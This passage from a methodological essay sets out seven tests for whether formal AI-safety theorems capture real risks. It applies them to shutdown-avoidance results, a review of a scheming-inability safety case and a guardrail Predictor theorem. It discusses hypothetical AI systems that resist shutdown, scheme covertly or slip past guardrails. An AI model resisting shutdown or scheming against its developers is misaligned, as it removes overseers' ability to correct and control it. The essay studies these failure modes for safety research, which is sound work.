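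The forum essayist disagreed, and claimed to have a good idea of what kind of theorems to look for, but had not yet formulated any and blamed a lack of mathematical training. That excuse is less convincing now that AI systems can supply a great deal of mathematical skill, as Levine's open problems show. More of the remaining difficulty is in stating the right theorem.

How much these drawbacks matter depends partly on whether developers can learn from their mistakes. According to the essay, theorems are less important if AI improves gradually and each generation provides plenty of data on how to make the next one safe, and most valuable if people get only one attempt, or a few. A commenter replied that if you think you have only one attempt, you should work on getting more, because something will always happen that the proof didn't cover. That is good advice when failures are visible and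 harmless, as with a robot that breaks boxes. It is much less helpful with a system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, because developers may learn nothing from the earlier attempts. A proof could help there if people can check its premises beforehand.

A theorem's value also depends on what people do with it. Thornley's theorems led to a training method that Cullen and colleagues tested on language models, so the work could be useful even if the original theorems described no real agent. It is harder to see what a developer would do differently after learning that no checker works for every program, except build systems that are easy to check, which engineers were already doing for trains.

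## Tests for whether a formal model still carries the worry

Anyone who reads or writes a safety theorem has to judge whether it bears on the danger they have in mind. The cases so far suggest seven tests, in roughly the order a researcher would need them:

1. Write down the target claim, with its scope and degree, before choosing a model.
2. List the bridge premises and mark the one that bears the most weight.
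3. Rename the loaded terms and check whether the proof still works.
4. Redescribe the same situation and check whether the result survives.
5. Look for a harmless system that satisfies the theorem and a dangerous one that escapes it.
6. Remove the assumptions one at a time.
7. Derive a prediction about trained systems.

A theorem that fails one of these tests can still be useful, but someone then has to show by other means how it bears on the worry.

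### The claim and its degree

For the warehouse robot, a target claim might be that when operators tell next year's robots to stop, the robots will prevent the shutdown more than once in every thousand attempts. This specifies the systems, the situation and the degree, while "robots will resist shutdown" leaves all three open. Writing the claim down first helps because every model makes some claims easy to state and others impossible, and researchers naturally drift towards the easy ones. The three-state model has no operator, so this claim can't be stated in it, and a researcher who had already written the claim down would notice that at once.

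People often leave out the degree of misalignment. Thorstad points out that a system is misaligned, strictly speaking, if it places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The argument for catastrophe requires much stronger misalignment, and he suggests two candidates. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent sees far less wrong with disempowering people than it should. In "rapid swamping", an agent values something else so highly that, in the agent's view, an achievable amount of that thing would outweigh the harm of disempowering people. Researchers have found many milder cases, such as an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys but learned to collect the keys instead. By themselves, those cases don't establish either of the stronger kinds.

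A model fails this test if people can state the claim only in the model's own terms, such as "most reward functions favour not ending up in Off". The test has a limit, because people often find out what they are worried about by building a model, so they will need to revise the first version of the claim. Keeping the old versions makes it easier to notice if the claim gets a little weaker with every draft.

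### The premise that bears the most weight

A list of bridge premises shows where to look for evidence. Suppose a theorem needs three independent premises, and we are 90%, 80% and 30% sure of them. The chance that all three are true is about 22%. Proving the 90% premise would raise this only to 24%, while proving the 30% premise would raise it to 72%. The safest premise is still tempting to work on because it is often the closest to the mathematics.

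Another test is to assume the argument's strongest premise and remove the theorem. If the target claim still follows, the theorem contributed little. The containment theorem does poorly on this test because its bridge premise, that useful superintelligent systems are too complicated to verify, already gives reason to worry without the theorem.

Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. The designers of the drug pump could have written down every premise they knew of without thinking of sleeping pills. Premises are especially easy to miss when they are built into a definition, as when "resists attempts to switch it off" is defined as "never enters Off".

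### Changing the words, then the description

Words such as "power", "harm" and "honest" have associations that a formal definition may not support. One check is to replace the word with a neutral phrase and reread the conclusion. "Optimal policies tend to seek power" becomes "optimal policies tend to go where the average best score is high", which is still interesting but less alarming. A stricter check is to keep the proof and substitute a harmless concept. The containment proof still works when "harm" is replaced with "printing the letter e", so it doesn't depend on anything specific to harm.

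This may only mean that the proof is very general. Engineers use the same arithmetic to find the load on a roof and on a bookshelf, and don't trust it any less for that. The test does show that the connection with harm has to come entirely from the bridge premises.

Changing the description instead tests whether a result depends on an arbitrary choice by the modeler. The warehouse robot has three jobs, and going to the Floor is best in 75% of assignments. Listing each job separately for each of four aisles gives 12 permanent states on the Floor side and raises the figure to 92%, although the robot hasn't changed. Thorstad's Dreamland splits the Off state in the same way.

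The new description has to fit the same situation, though. If the robot's reward depends on the aisle, the longer list is the right one. Nobody can yet settle such questions for future AI systems, so researchers should report how much the result varies with the description, not just the version with the most striking figure.

### Exceptions on both sides

Seeking power in the technical sense is neither sufficient nor necessary for danger. The robot that picks its destination at random counts as seeking power but is harmless, while a robot that sets fire to the warehouse and then switches itself off is dangerous even though it has given up all its options.

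We test a proof of safety by looking for a dangerous system that it certifies and a safe system that it can't. The drug pump with the sleeping pills is an example of the first, and the program that searches for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture is probably an example of the second.

One can nearly always invent an exception, but an exotic one, such as the random robot that nobody would sell, does little to weaken a claim about what is likely. The exceptions that matter are those that training might plausibly produce or an adversary could find.

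### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Occasionally somebody can prove that an informal idea and its formal definition cover exactly the same cases. The logician Georg Kreisel did this for logical validity in a 1967 paper, and *Squeezing arguments* (Smith 2010) explains the reasoning.

Take the argument "All robots are machines; no machine sleeps; so no robot sleeps". It is valid in virtue of its form. Whatever things we suppose the world contains, and whichever of them we take "robot", "machine" and "sleeps" to apply to, the premises are never true while the conclusion is false. This explanation is still informal. For instance, it leaves open how large a collection of things we may suppose. Kreisel showed that it nevertheless picks out exactly one set of arguments in first-order logic, the standard formal language for reasoning with words like "all", "some", "and" and "not":

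1. If an argument has a proof in a standard system of logic, it is valid. Each rule of the system leads only from truths to truths, so a chain of them does too.
2. If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample among the natural numbers. "Some robots are machines; some machines sleep; so some robots sleep" does have one. Let "robot" mean an even number, "machine" a prime number, and "sleeps" is odd. The premises are true, because 2 is an even prime and 3 is an odd one, but no even number is odd.
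3. If an argument has no counterexample among the natural numbers, it has a proof. This is a theorem, and it follows from the usual proof that first-order logic is complete.

Every provable argument is valid, every valid argument lacks a numerical counterexample, and every argument that lacks one is provable. The informal idea of validity therefore covers the same arguments as two exact ideas, provability and the lack of a numerical counterexample.

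Kreisel's squeezing argument is more ambitious than Carnap's explication, because Kreisel proved something about the informal concept and didn't just replace it. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) treats the squeezing argument as one form of a broader method that Kreisel called informal rigour and likened to "philosophical proof". Kreisel saw himself as defending the old-fashioned idea that we find good definitions by analysing the notions we already have.

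A squeeze needs a condition that is clearly sufficient for the informal notion, another that is clearly necessary, and a theorem that the necessary one implies the sufficient one. Most informal notions can't be pinned down this way. Smith's example is "tall". Every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet, but plenty of men over five feet are not over seven, so the necessary condition doesn't imply the sufficient one.

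Smith argues that a squeezing argument also needs somebody to have sharpened the informal notion first. In "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O", the premise can't be true without the conclusion, but the reason is chemistry, not logical form. Ordinary intuitions about validity don't settle whether this argument is valid. They do once we decide to talk about validity in virtue of form, but we could have sharpened the notion differently, for example by requiring the premises to be relevant to the conclusion. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* argues that squeezing arguments fail to capture any single informal notion of validity. Strawson's complaint about changing the subject can therefore still apply to the sharpening, even if the squeezing argument that follows is flawless.

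One bridge premise in AI safety is a good candidate for a squeeze. The undecidability theorems show that no program of a certain formal kind can do a task, and people infer that no step-by-step procedure can. Smith thinks a squeezing argument is available here once we sharpen "computable" to mean computable by a finite procedure with simple rules. That makes this premise about as secure as a bridge premise can be. "Harm" is much more like "tall". Killing everybody is clearly harmful, and a harmful act must at least affect somebody, but no theorem will show that every act that affects somebody kills everybody.

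Safety researchers seldom need a full squeezing argument. To certify a system as safe, they only need a formal condition that is clearly sufficient for safety and that useful systems can meet. To justify a warning, they only need a condition that is clearly sufficient for danger and that real systems are likely to meet.

### Removing assumptions

Removing a model's assumptions one at a time shows which ones the result depends on. Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality and found that agents still tended to keep their options open. Carey found that the reassuring result of the off-switch game, that the robot lets a human switch it off, no longer holds without the assumption that the robot's set of possible rewards is correct. A theorem fails this test if it depends on an assumption that is false of the systems people are worried about.

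Changing assumptions one at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. In the off-switch game, a robot that is 60% sure the boxes are junk will still ask an operator who makes mistakes 1% of the time, and a robot that is 99% sure will still ask an operator who never makes mistakes. But a robot that is 99% sure won't ask an operator who makes mistakes 1% of the time, because it stops asking once her error rate passes about 0.8%. Testing either change alone would therefore suggest that the robot always asks.

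### A prediction that could fail

If a theorem and its bridge premises together tell us something about real systems, some observation should be able to count against them. Krakovna and Kramar's result does well on this test. If training picks at random among the goals that fit its data, a robot in an unfamiliar warehouse should avoid shutdown at least 75% of the time when there are three jobs, and at least 97% of the time when there are 30. Somebody could train many robots and count how many avoid shutdown. If 40% did so in both warehouses, training could not be picking goals at random. A rate that stayed the same whatever the number of jobs would favour Thorstad's view that agents learn general lessons about whole classes of options.

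A model fails if its defenders could reconcile it with any result. For example, the claim that "sufficiently intelligent agents will resist shutdown" is hard to test if people can always reply that an agent that complied wasn't intelligent enough.

A failed prediction doesn't show which premise was wrong, and a successful one may hold only for the systems researchers tested. For claims about a permanent loss of control, the prediction has to be about an earlier, milder sign, and choosing that sign requires its own bridge premise.

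### Objections from outside

The people who build a formal model are badly placed to run these tests on it, because they have already decided it is good. Other industries deal with this by asking outsiders to review a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one arguing that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Reviewers can check a safety case in much the same way as a theorem, because both support a claim with premises.

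Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe how six people did so, each working about one day a week for three months:

1. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts before hearing anyone else's.
2. The team worked out what the case was for, which system it covered and what its terms meant.
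3. Two reviewers took one branch of the argument each, examined every step, and then criticised each other's work.
4. They listed the objections, which they call defeaters, and labelled each with the step it challenges. Where they could, they suggested a repair.
5. Others weighed the evidence, looked for counterexamples and built complete arguments for the opposite conclusion.
6. At the end, the team went back to the first set of doubts to see whether they had dropped any.

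The last step turned up several points that the structured work had not developed, such as the case's focus on whether the model can scheme rather than whether it is inclined to. The published list has 20 objections, 10 of which Google DeepMind had already raised itself. Labelling the objections this way makes it harder for a developer to answer the easy ones and pass over the rest.

The first objection on the list is that the claim is broader than the argument for it. The claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but most of the argument is about severe harm through scheming, so it wouldn't cover a model that caused a disaster without hiding anything. Barrett and colleagues took the broad wording to be deliberate and to rest on the assumption that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

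That relies heavily on the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The diagram of the safety case cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. They offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

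The CrowdStrike incident is a good counterexample to the premise. The other incident is a weaker one by the reviewers' own standard. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which was $1 billion for financial losses. Both incidents were accidents, so they count against the wide claim but provide little evidence about scheming.

Reviews of this kind have a bias in the other direction, since the team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. The team also held the case to the standard of a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make one. A list of objections doesn't show how likely each is to be right. Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally and found the exercise valuable, but not its outputs.

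### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The seven tests came from the theorems covered so far, so those theorems can't show whether the tests work on others. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contains a newer theorem. The worry behind it is that AI systems pick up hidden goals, either by imitating people or because training rewards them for the results of their actions.

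One proposal is a Predictor that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. It learns from a fixed dataset in which "someone claimed X" and "X" are different kinds of record, so it can learn what people claim without treating those claims as true. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A guardrail uses the Predictor's estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

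Ideally, the Predictor would give exactly the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and its data. A real one will make errors. If it underestimated the harm from each answer in a series, the guardrail could let them all through, and together they could lead to disaster.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a harmful event H, compared with never answering, by more than a chosen threshold, A_safe. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands with a similar training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the ideal. Two quantities matter:

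- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the Predictors are random.
- C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share within any band.

The theorem is that at every step of training,

Pr(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To see why, suppose that at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in each band before training, and that training multiplies this share by at most 50. Then no band can have more than 50 dangerous Predictors in a million, no matter how training moves Predictors between bands. The overall chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is therefore at most 1 in 20,000.

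Some risk remains even if the Predictor is not dangerous in this sense, because A_safe allows a certain amount. If A_safe allows the odds of H to double, a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster can become about 2 in 10,000.

The theorem covers only misalignment in the Predictor itself and harms that would take many coordinated errors or very large ones. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, adversarial prompts, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, and interactions among multiple Predictors.

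### How the predictor theorem does

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Target claim | Passes |
| Bridge premises | Passes, but the premises do nearly all the work |
| Renaming | The proof works for any event, harmful or not |
| Redescription | The inequality survives, but the case for a small bound is in trouble |
| Exceptions | A dangerous system escapes, as the paper acknowledges |
| Removing assumptions | Passes in part |
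| Prediction | Passes, but the experiments are still to come |

The target claim is unusually clear about which system it covers and how much risk is too much, but the designer still has to define H. Bengio and colleagues admit that defining H well enough to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem alone. They reply that H needn't be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. But the guardrail is what prevents harm, and it won't block harms that H omits.

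Bengio and colleagues also state their bridge premises explicitly. One is that a perfect Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe over a whole deployment. This has to be assumed because 100 answers that each raise the odds of H by 1% could together raise them 2.7-fold. The most important premise is that C_bad is small. The theorem requires only that it be finite. If one Predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies that share by a million, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in training steers towards dangerous Predictors, so training would concentrate on them only by accident. This argument is plausible but informal, and the theorem adds little to it beyond a multiplication.

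For the renaming test, let H be the event that 10,000 students pass an exam. The guardrail would now withhold helpful answers, and the Predictor could help the students only through a long run of coordinated errors. The proof doesn't change, so the theorem is about blocking a named event, and only the designer's choice of event connects it with harm. "Honest" here means only that the Predictor doesn't shape its answers to bring anything about, so the answers can still be wrong.

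Describing the same harm differently causes more trouble. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If each error has a probability of 1 in 100 and the errors are independent, the probability of all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But if all the errors come from a single mistaken belief, such as that it is harmless to encourage people to avoid their friends, and that belief has a probability of 1 in 100, then the probability of the disaster is also 1 in 100.

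Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if their errors barely affect the training loss. They expect a systematic misunderstanding to conflict with paraphrases and logical consequences that training also checks, and those checks would probably catch crude misunderstandings. But trained systems do learn general features, as the CoinRun agent did, so errors with a shared cause are not unusual.

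It is easy to find a dangerous system that falls outside the theorem's definition of danger. Suppose the data include nothing about taking painkillers with sleeping pills. A perfect Predictor would assign the combination a low probability of harm, and the guardrail would let the advice through. This Predictor would not count as dangerous, because the definition measures harm by the perfect Predictor's own probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't establish whether the data are good enough to recognise a hazard. A harmless Predictor could also come from training that breaks the rules, for example if developers chose between two versions by asking which had worked out better for users.

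If we drop the limit on C_bad, a weaker result remains. With enough training, the Predictor approaches the perfect one, so it becomes as safe as the perfect one would be behind the same guardrail. But this doesn't guarantee safety at any particular point in training, and every real system stops training at some point. Dropping the rule against rewarding consequences doesn't change the proof. The rule makes the Predictor "disinterested", but it supports the theorem only through the informal argument that C_bad is small.

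The theorem leads to predictions. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with a similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though finding none would not confirm it. Researchers could also check whether anything that affects training, such as the size of the gradients, correlates with a Predictor being dangerous. If so, training might favour dangerous Predictors by accident.

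Measuring R_shell directly would be very difficult, because it concerns random Predictors that happen to have a low loss, and random networks almost never do. Bengio and colleagues mention sampling methods from statistical physics that might help. They leave the experiments to future work and haven't yet supplied a complete method for turning raw text into the two kinds of record. Once somebody can train such a Predictor, a good first experiment would look for misjudgements of harm that share a single cause, since the case for a small bound depends on these being rare.
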